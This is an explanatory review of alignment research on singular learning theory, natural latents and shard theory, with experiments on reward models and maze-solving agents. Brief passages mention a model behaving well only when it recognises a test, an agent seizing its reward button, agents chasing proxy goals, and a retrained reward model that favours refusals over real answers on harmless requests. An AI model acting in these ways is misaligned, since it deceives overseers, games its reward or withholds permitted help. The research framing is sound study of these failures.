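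Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model, on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads mostly respond alike. The small remaining variance separated the heads of the induction circuit from those that predict common word sequences. Earlier work had already identified that circuit, so the experiment validated the method but did not uncover a new mechanism.

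Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and joined each token to its nearest neighbours in a graph. They then searched the graph for groups with many internal links and few external ones, and found 510 clusters. Many of these separate different uses of the same character. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication falls into a different cluster from one that marks emphasis.

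Their explanation is that tokens which follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. They derive this from a decomposition of the true distribution of text into patterns, but nobody knows that distribution, so the link between a given cluster and a given pattern remains a hypothesis. As a check, they compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into many simpler components. Half of the clusters had a counterpart among the features of a somewhat larger Pythia model. These matches are good evidence that both methods detect something real, but they don't settle whether the other half of the clusters are real. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters concern punctuation, grammar, code and notation, which one would expect a 14-million-parameter model to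 know.

### When an example helps and when it hurts

A related tool measures how one training example affects the network's loss on another. Classical influence functions estimate how the loss on example j would change if example i counted for slightly more in training, but they require inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which has no inverse in a singular model. The Bayesian version avoids the inversion by using −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j), the negative covariance of the two examples' losses, again over sampled weights. A negative value means that giving example i more weight would lower the loss on example j.

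Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived two predictions from SLT. Suppose that during a transition a share p of the posterior has moved to a new solution. The covariance then gains an extra term

p(1 − p) × d_i × d_j

where d_i is the difference between the two solutions in average loss on example i, and d_j is the same for j. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the posterior is evenly split and only 0.09 when 90% of it has moved. Influence should therefore peak in mid-transition, most of all for the examples on which the two solutions disagree. If d_i and d_j have opposite signs, the extra term can also reverse the direction of the influence.

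Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. Such a network learns to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog example improved the network's predictions about the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog gave a similar curve for its effect over time. Removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when that period coincided with the predicted peak in the example's influence.

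These experiments could have contradicted the prediction, and the retraining shows that the effect is causal. But the results are not evidence for SLT alone, because earlier mathematics had already established the order in which such linear networks learn, and classical influence functions show similar swings once a damping term makes them computable. Lee and colleagues report that in language models, the influence of structural tokens such as brackets changes abruptly at stages that earlier work had identified.

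### A staircase in reinforcement learning

SLT concerns models that predict data, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning acts to gain reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. They assumed that the weight given to a policy falls exponentially with its regret, and used this to prove a version of the free energy formula. The formula implies that learning should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

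An agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a gridworld. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent went through three phases. At first it moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region and took the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change of phase, regret fell and the estimated LLC rose, both in sharp steps.

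In the middle phase, the agent behaved like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand wall. It went where the reward usually was, which is simpler than looking for it. The theory offers a reason why such policies come first, which the CoinRun experiments did not. But the staircase shows only when the policy changed. To find out what the policy was, Elliott and colleagues drew the agent's preferred direction in every square.

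### Choosing data to shape the network

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in its data, then one can also start from a desired response and solve for the change in data. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. To first order, a small change dh in the data mixture shifts the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh, where χ is now a matrix of susceptibilities. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired shift is dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix.

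Their first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then trained new models in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual towards the loss, with four models for each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at a weight of zero, and formed earlier at two and four. The models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two. The method contributed the list of tokens, but someone who already understood the circuit could have predicted the direction of these effects, since training does little to teach a network to copy repeated text that doesn't count towards its loss.

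The second experiment is closer to the alignment problem. A network has to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. Wang and Murfet excluded from the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A network could therefore fit the data perfectly by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Most networks trained this way learn to count, but some learn the correct rule, which is to check the nesting. The researchers measured how each training string affected the LLC of networks that had learned either rule, and generated more strings of the most informative types. Both rules gave the same answer on every added string.

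Strings that were almost correctly nested raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended, and all 100 networks trained with them learned to count. Their average accuracy on the strings left out of training was 0.4%, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data. Strings of another type, with almost equal counts, were supposed to favour the nesting solution by raising the LLC of the counting solution. They did raise average accuracy to 49.7%, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered that of the nesting solution more. Wang and Murfet suspect that the change in the data was too large for a first-order formula.

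### A reward model with nine billion parameters

The first practical use came in September 2026. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses from pairs in which one response was preferred to the other. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

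They used a benchmark, RM-Bench, that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. On its Easy questions the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, on the Hard questions the worse answer is, and on the Normal ones the styles match. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train the reward model on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. Sample weights around the result and compute how each pair affects the average loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard questions.
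3. Ask for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on the other two, and solve for a weight for each pair.
4. Retrain from the start with those weights, swapping the preferred and rejected answers wherever a weight is negative.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The gap between Easy and Hard, which reflects reliance on style, shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy with matched styles did not improve, so the new model is less biased but no better at judging content. Penalising length alone did much worse. On a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

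The retraining also had a serious side effect. On harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy on the Easy questions fell from 96% to 52%, because the retrained model no longer reliably ranked a real answer above a refusal. Since each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause, and they found 2,112 heavily down-weighted pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Resetting those weights to 1 removed about two-thirds of the damage and left the main gain intact. A more detailed target with 15 quantities avoided the problem but gained less on the Hard questions and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

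A rival method, SteerRM, needs no training and suppresses formatting features while the model runs. With other reward models, it has raised scores on the Hard questions by up to 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for Wang and colleagues. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

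It is debatable how much of the success is due to SLT. The requested changes were about as large as the losses, far outside the range in which the formula is valid. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only the direction, and that the direction's usefulness for changes this large is an empirical finding. They also grant that patterning can be seen as an older idea, data selection by influence functions, carried out over a posterior. They controlled scores on a benchmark, whereas the earlier experiments aimed at circuits and algorithms inside the network.

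### How far the measurements scale

Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it, and a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates even for large models. Measurements on the largest models are less detailed than those on small ones.

| Parameters | What researchers measured |
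|---|---|
| 3 million | LLC throughout training, matched to circuits (Hoogland and colleagues) |
| 1.4 billion | Whether clusters found in a 14-million-parameter model stay coherent (Gordon and colleagues) |
| 6.9 billion | LLC, compared with how far a model can be compressed (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*) |
| 9 billion | Effect of each training pair on benchmark losses (Wang and colleagues) |
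| 27 billion | Accuracy after retraining with the weights computed at 9 billion (Wang and colleagues) |

Nobody computed a quantity from SLT for the 27-billion-parameter model. The borrowed weights raised that model's accuracy on the Hard questions by 13.6 points, but the gain was only 2.8 points in a Llama model of a different design.

Most of these results come from Timaeus and its collaborators. In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun published an outside test, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first intervened on Pythia-1B, without using SLT, to identify which of its 144 attention heads and other components help it close brackets, and found 26. Then they asked whether the components that matter most are also the ones whose weights are most tightly constrained.

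In the finished model, ranking the components by estimated LLC agreed fairly well with ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation dropped to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit. During training, a component's geometry and importance tended to change together, but much of this was a trend shared by the whole model.

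More troublingly, they found that the sampler, at standard settings, moved each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions, so the estimate was no longer local. When the spring was stiff enough to prevent this, the loss contributed almost nothing to the result. Estimates can therefore be consistent and still describe the wrong region. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and at one setting the remaining correction was about 0.03%. The estimate also kept growing as they changed the temperature, without settling on a single value. They tested only one model on one artificial task, and Hoogland and colleagues had found that in their much smaller regression model the LLC showed stage boundaries that curvature statistics did not. Still, the case for preferring the LLC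 to older measures is weaker at a billion parameters than in the toy models.

### What engineers can use, and what is still out of reach

The reward model is a clear case of SLT-based measurements changing how a model is trained, at a size that developers use. But nobody has yet used an LLC or a susceptibility to judge whether a model is safe. In early 2025 Timaeus acknowledged that its scientific results did not establish a benefit for safety, and hoped to demonstrate concrete improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It had begun two projects with UK AISI, one on whether SLT could distinguish memorised test answers from real ability, and the other on what limits on compression imply for the theft of model weights.

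Moving into experiments has clearly made the programme more useful as a tool. Engineers can estimate an LLC with DevInterp, a software library published by Timaeus, and patterning uses such measurements to weight a dataset.

The 2023 plan was to catch misaligned values as they form, and a complexity measure is far from enough to do that. Two solutions can have the same LLC and do different things. In the toy model of superposition, for example, the hexagon and the second pentagon both have an LLC of 8.5. In every successful intervention so far, the researchers also knew beforehand what they were looking for. They had either networks that counted brackets and networks that checked nesting, or a benchmark that separated style from substance. To apply patterning to a model's values, researchers would need examples of the good and bad versions to measure, or a test that tells them apart. They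 would get neither from a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

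## Natural latents: a theorem about shared concepts and the search for them in trained networks

Measuring whether a model has good values requires something inside the model that corresponds to the things people value. People cared about friends and trees long before they knew of the quantum fields that make up both. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this as the pointers problem, in which an AI needs its own version of the concepts that human values refer to before it can learn those values, and someone has to find that version in the AI.

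The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can predict exactly the same observations with entirely different internal structures. Wentworth's starting conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that minds mostly don't diverge like this in practice. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, describes the hypothesis as the claim that there are compact summaries of the world, useful for prediction, on which a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge. One everyday argument for it is that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already singled out most of the things a word might mean.

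The hypothesis is broad and hard to test. Natural latents are an attempt to replace part of it with a theorem.

### The two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the probability of everything they could observe in two parts of it, X₁ and X₂:

P[X₁, X₂ | M_A] = P[X₁, X₂ | M_B]

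Here M_A and M_B are the two models. Each also contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that explains how the parts are related. Alice might explain a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, so her latent is the bias. Bob might predict the same numbers with a large neural network, so his latent is some complicated pattern of activations. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that Bob's latent contains hers, without knowing anything else about his model.

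Two conditions on her latent, written Λ, settle the matter. The first is mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ]

To someone who already knows Λ, seeing one part of the environment gives no further information about the other. The other condition is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Formally, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, where the entropy H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

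Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is redundant, because anyone can work it out from either part, but it explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A complete copy of X₁ mediates, because once you know it, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂, but you can't reconstruct the copy from X₂. An exact natural latent, which satisfies both conditions, exists only if the parts always agree on some quantity and are independent once that quantity is fixed. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are long strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated, the shared half is an exact natural latent.

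The standard physical example is a gas in a closed box. Any fair-sized region of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Collisions between molecules quickly scramble everything else, so two separated regions have almost nothing in common beyond the temperature. This is true whoever observes the gas, so Wentworth and Lorell expect very different minds to arrive at the concept of temperature.

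### Why Bob's latent must contain Alice's

The central theorem concerns two variables, Λ and Λ′, over the same parts. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell explain that whatever the parts share has to pass through Λ, and Λ′ is something the parts share.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

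Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Bob's only has to mediate, which it does if it fully explains how the two parts are related. The theorem then implies that Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever else Bob's contains. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, and the two agents represent the same concept in different ways.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't get this guarantee under weaker conditions. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

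Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits that the two parts still share once Λ is fixed, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing either part alone. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so small errors in the conditions produce at most a small error in the translation. The bound does not cover every approximation that matters, however. When a reader asked what happens if Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions, the reply was that the theorems are not always robust to this. A version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, is. A person and a capable AI will never agree exactly about anything complicated, so this limits the simple version more than the formula suggests.

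### A thousand coin flips

Suppose we flip a coin with an unknown probability p of heads 1,000 times and split the flips into two halves of 500. Given p, the flips are independent, so the two halves are independent and mediation holds exactly. Either half gives an estimate of p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is about 0.02 when p is near 50%. The two estimates will therefore be close, so redundancy holds approximately.

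Whether the bias satisfies redundancy depends on how the flips are divided into parts. If each flip is a separate part, redundancy fails badly, because a single flip gives very little information about p. The bias does pass the weaker, all-but-one version of the test, because 999 flips are about as good as 1,000 for estimating p. But the proven error bound grows with the number of parts, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks.

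Another problem is that p has infinitely many decimal places and 500 flips leave most of them undetermined, so strictly speaking the entropy of p given one half of the flips is far from zero. One remedy is to replace p with a coarser variable. Wentworth and Lorell take two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the true bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

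The other remedy is to relax redundancy, requiring only that the second part add little information about Λ once the first is known, rather than that one part leave little uncertainty about Λ. The added information is the conditional mutual information I(Λ; X₂ | X₁). For the coin, the second 500 flips reduce the standard error from 0.022 to 0.016, a gain of half a bit, compared with nearly four bits from the first 500. Variables that satisfy this looser condition are called stochastic natural latents, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* sets out the strict kind. Stochastic latents are easier to find, but their guarantees are weaker and more awkward to state.

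Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the difference hardly matters, because wherever a stochastic natural latent exists there is also a deterministic one whose errors are at most a constant factor larger. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. That August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through it for about 20 hours and found a step in which the error could grow without limit. They could not repair the proof, but their numerical searches suggested that the conjecture was true. The worst case they found was a pair of fair coins that agree about 89% of the time. The best deterministic latent for those coins has a total error of half a bit, which is 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one.

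Lorell proved the conjecture in 2026, after about a month of work with language models that wrote the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The constant in that proof was 1,771. Other people, also working with AI models, have since reduced it to 96, and the true value is at least 1.948. The problem was stated precisely enough for a stranger to work on, though one of the people who reduced the constant said he did not think it was especially important to the wider agenda.

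### How to look for one inside a network

In principle the conditions tell an interpretability researcher what to check. Suppose that a network has learned to predict Alice's die.

1. Choose two parts of the data, such as the first 100 rolls and the next 100.
2. Pick some directions in the network's activations, by any method at all.
3. Test whether the two parts are independent given those activations. If they are, the activations must encode the bias, and perhaps other things too.
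4. Test whether each part alone is enough to predict the activations. If so, they contain nothing about the die that the bias does not.

Activations that pass both tests are equivalent to what Alice calls the bias. The main attraction of the approach is that researchers can conclude this without working out how the network computes those activations.

This would be straightforward for a die. For photographs, step 3 means measuring how much two patches of an image still have in common after controlling for hundreds or thousands of activations, and no dataset contains enough images that match on all of them. Researchers therefore have to approximate, and the result may depend on which approximation they choose. One reader asked whether the checks on a large language model would be statistical or would come from an analysis of its mechanism, and the reply was that this was still a big open question.

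Wentworth's most encouraging experiment came before the current definitions. By 2022 he had tried a rough version of the idea on a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. Such a generator turns a list of input numbers z into an image x. For a small change in the input, the image changes by

dx = J dz

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each input number. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits J into separate directions of change, each with a number for its strength. Strong directions are ways in which the image can readily vary. Directions with a strength near zero are changes that no small adjustment of the input will produce.

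Wentworth first took two separately trained generators and found inputs for which they produced nearly the same image. The directions in which that image could vary were roughly the same for both. He then compared patches of a single image, using only the rows of J for each patch. If a local version of the hypothesis is right, non-adjacent patches should depend strongly on the same few input directions and otherwise respond to different ones. The shared directions correspond to a redundant variable, and the lack of other overlap resembles mediation. He reported that the prediction was basically correct.

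This is weak evidence, as he said himself. He called it rough heuristic testing, had not derived the predictions carefully from the theory, and described the outcome only in forum comments, without figures. A generator also builds every image from one fairly short list of numbers, so we would expect distant patches to share some of those numbers even if the theory were wrong. The method tracks how the output responds to the input, which reveals little about what happens in between.

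In late 2023 and early 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months on a more ambitious project, an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them, for example to move one person's head. They hoped the edits would match human concepts better than those of existing tools. They deliberately took the quickest and crudest option at every step, to see whether the theory would work without much refinement. It did not work very well, and Wentworth judged the results about as good as those from the digit network, where the goal had been only to move anything in any natural way. He and Lorell now consider the project a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from it. They had taken so many shortcuts that a failure could be due to the theory or to any one of them.

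Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. The pair were working on another image generator at the end of 2024, but John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports no result from it. The experimental record is therefore thin, and there appears to be no published case in which somebody has measured both errors on a trained network's activations and found them small.

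A fairer test would use a system whose latents are already known. One forum member proposed training a network to output variables that leave its inputs as independent as possible, with a penalty for carrying more information than necessary. The inputs could come from the Ising model, a well-understood model of interacting magnets on a grid, and the researcher could compare the network's variables with the ones physicists use. Unlike the image editor, this test could provide evidence against the hypothesis if the variables didn't match.

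Wentworth's choice of image generators has kept his work apart from most interpretability research, which concentrates on language models. He argues that text is already a product of human concepts, so a pattern relating the word "dog" to the word "human" is only distantly related to the animals themselves, whereas pixels are closer to the physical world. His critics find this odd. One pointed out that an image is a grid of coloured dots seen from one angle, while text comes with much of the useful processing already done. Wentworth replied that this processing is exactly what he wants to understand. Another researcher doubted that the choice matters for now, since networks presumably learn by similar laws in both domains. That seems right for someone who wants to know how neural networks organise what they learn, but it is less clear for Wentworth, who wants to learn what there is in the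 world for a network to represent.

### Networks that resemble one another

Researchers have far more evidence on the related question of whether separately trained networks end up with similar internal representations. The best-known positive answer is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that models trained on similar data may come to arrange what they represent in related ways. The extent of this convergence is contested, according to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026).

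In their own experiment, Ognev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model and have to label its features from scratch. Ognev and colleagues instead trained a single dictionary of features for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned the tokens to ensure that all four were processing the same passage.

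On average, the shared dictionary accounted for 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. When each model selected features by itself, the four models mostly selected the same ones for the same text. The strengths of those features correlated 1.8 times as well across models as they did when the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched them afterwards. The researchers could add new models later without changing the dictionary, and its feature descriptions still applied.

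Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the system for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that these models can share a dictionary. They also cite work in which autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points learned mostly different features. Older studies found that image networks often develop similar circuits, but that networks trained on the same algebraic task, with the same architecture and data order, can learn different representations.

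Results like these make the natural abstraction hypothesis more plausible, but they don't test the two conditions. Ognev and colleagues did not divide the world into two parts and check whether a feature made them independent. Four models might share a feature only because their training data shared a quirk. The theorem could also hold for two networks whose features look nothing alike, because it allows Bob to encode Alice's latent in any form. The most serious criticism of the theory concerns this freedom.

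### Objections and replies

In 2023 three researchers published a long review of Wentworth's agenda, with formal proofs of some results he had only sketched. They were sympathetic to its aims but thought he had overstated its progress. One of their objections was that information theory ignores how information is encoded. Cryptography, for example, uses functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled by such a function still determines the original, so H(original | scrambled) is zero and the two are equivalent by this measure, even though nobody who holds only the scrambled version can read it. Similarly, the theorem may guarantee that a network's activations determine a human concept but leave the translation impossible to carry out.

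Wentworth agreed entirely, and said in 2023 that this was the main thing he was working on. The 2025 theorem has the same gap. The gap is probably less worrying for trained networks than for ciphers, since a network has to use its own variables, which favours keeping them in a usable form. But this argument depends on facts about networks and training that the theorem does not cover.

The reviewers also objected that the results depend on how one divides up the world. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of some point. Their positions then share one piece of information, which is the side they are on. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example those two quantities share no information. Wentworth answered that physical locality favours some divisions over others, because no sensible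 observer would use variables that mix the states of five distant places. One reviewer was not persuaded, since the centre of mass is a sensible variable that mixes distant places. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂. That is enough for a theorem, but the natural abstraction hypothesis also needs a reason why different minds would divide the world in the same way.

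A third complaint, which has had a better answer, was that the early theorems described what remains of a signal at infinite distance, whereas useful concepts apply at finite distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth conceded the point, and natural latents were his response. Their error bounds apply to two parts of the world however far apart they are.

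Many human concepts may also not have this form. One reader asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, no single one of them reveals that there are three things. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* partly addresses this by suggesting that everyday concepts are structures built from several natural latents under different conditions, but those structures had yet to be worked out. A commenter on the 2025 update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the design of the human mind, so an AI would have no reason to form them. The theorem could still apply to an AI that predicted laughter as well as people do, but only if humour satisfied the two conditions, which nobody has shown. This objection matters more for alignment than the one about numbers, because human values involve many concepts like love and humour.

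Other critics wonder what could refute the hypothesis. If the claim is only that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts, any pair of systems with different concepts can be treated as an exception. One critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if such pairs don't. The two conditions are more open to refutation, because for any given variable and any two parts of the world, they either hold to within a stated error or they don't.

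That makes the lack of experiments more awkward. The 2023 reviewers noted that Wentworth had announced almost two years earlier that he planned to test the hypothesis empirically, and that no major test had followed. He replied that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, and that the unsettled details were the ones where it was hardest to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. This is a reasonable way for one person to work, but it has left everyone else with little to check.

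### Why few people have joined

In the 2025 update, Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold on the problem of abstraction and says his main focus is now finding the next foothold. He distinguishes two ways to proceed. One is to start from physical systems and look for summaries that suit them, as temperature suits a gas. Natural latents came out of this work. They specify which information a summary has to carry, but they specify much less about its form or the laws that relate one summary to another.

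The other way starts from trained networks. Wentworth would like to discover how a network represents structure in its environment without knowing beforehand what that structure is, so that he could read the structure off the network. He calls this side much more wide open. He thinks singular learning theory is probably a necessary foundation for it but does not answer the central question.

An experimenter who wanted to help would therefore struggle to get started. Timaeus can give a newcomer a trained network and a procedure that returns an LLC, even if the number is sometimes unreliable. The natural latent conditions can be used to score a candidate variable, but they don't specify how to find one among millions of combinations of activations, or how to choose the two parts of the world. Someone first has to supply a theory of representation, which is the work Wentworth and Lorell have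 found hardest to share.

Others who joined the work have mostly done mathematics. Harwood and Gillen checked a proof, others lowered a constant with the help of AI models, and a post in March 2026 related natural latents to condensation, Sam Eisenstat's separate theory of concepts. Interest in the wider hypothesis seems to have fallen, and one of the 2023 reviewers later had the impression that people discussed it much less. Wentworth had hoped that alignment research would soon settle on shared foundations and speed up as a result. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on this and expected to do more of the work himself, with help from a narrower set of people on narrower projects.

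## Shard theory and the maze experiments that tested it

Shard theory concerns how an agent comes to value some of the things it has concepts for, whereas natural latents concern which concepts a mind will form. Pope, Turner and colleagues presented the theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July 2022. They started with people because human learning is the only process known to have produced human values, and argued that reinforcement learning shapes artificial agents in a broadly similar way.

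Suppose somebody tells a joke and a friend smiles. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, the smile activates the joke-teller's reward circuitry and triggers credit assignment, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or to visit the friend. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard that activates in situations involving friends.

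A shard can begin as little more than a reflex. The theory's standard example, which *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) retells, is a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around in search of one, and then to model where one might be, by which point the juice shard can take part in planning. Pope and Turner use the term "bidding" to describe how several active shards together determine the agent's choice. The juice shard makes plans that end in juice more likely, and other shards make other plans more likely.

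David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes the theory's aim as explaining the systematic relationships between an agent's reinforcement history and the values it learns. Developers who understood those relationships could choose rewards that produce the values they want. Partial success would also help, because an agent with many values could have some good ones.

### What reward does to an agent

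In his essay "Reward is not the optimization target," Turner makes that claim about artificial agents. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If a trainer rewarded a robot by pressing a button whenever it put trash in a bin, a reward optimizer would seize the button. Turner expects that this robot would not, because its network was computing things about trash and bins when the rewards came, and the rewards strengthened those computations. The robot may later come to understand the button, but pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and collect less trash, so its present values give it a reason to leave the button alone.

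Turner argues that training selects equally for reward and for anything that always accompanies it. This is his answer to the usual objection that selecting agents for high reward should produce agents that want reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people want other things. Some theorems show that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

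Turner restricted the argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of the environment. One critic objected that the restriction doesn't help, since such an algorithm can still produce a network that has learned to plan, and the network may plan for reward. In 2025 Turner conceded a larger limit. He had not understood in 2022 that a language model's initial training on text could give it thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that reinforcement learning might then strengthen those thoughts.

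Shard theory's main rival is the view that an agent predicts the consequences of its options, scores them by one fixed standard and takes the best, whatever the situation. Much of the older worry about AI depends on this view, because a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong standard would apply it everywhere. Turner denies that a trained agent will usually have a single objective that stays the same across situations, though he allows that agents can plan or weigh consequences.

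### Predictions before the results

In November 2022 Turner admitted that calling the idea a "theory" may have been a mistake, since it did not yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction in a comment on Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022). He expected that an agent that learned to solve mazes with the exit always somewhere on the right would search for the exit but also have a component that favoured going right. He also expected it to generalise competently in different ways in different contexts.

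Langosco and colleagues had already trained agents that were almost ideal for testing this. In one of their games, a mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. They trained 15 networks, the first with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and others chose the 5×5 network. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Its input is a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares.

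On 1 March 2023 the team published a list of questions and invited readers to assign probabilities to the answers. It had finished its first experiments but had released no results, and it promised to release them however they came out. The team asked whether the network would have a single objective, several goals that depended on context, or something stranger. It also asked which distances in a maze would affect the mouse's choices, and what share of the activations the team would have to edit to send the mouse somewhere else.

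The team members recorded their predictions as they worked. This is more than most researchers in the field do, but it is weaker than registering a trial, because outsiders saw the questions but not the team's answers. The team said it would publish a review of its predictions later, but LessWrong's topic page *Shard Theory* (2026), which lists more than 50 posts, doesn't include one. Turner also admitted that in his excitement he had not written down a prediction before trying what became the most striking experiment.

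### Where the mouse went

The team reported its first results ten days later in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a fuller paper of the same name in October.

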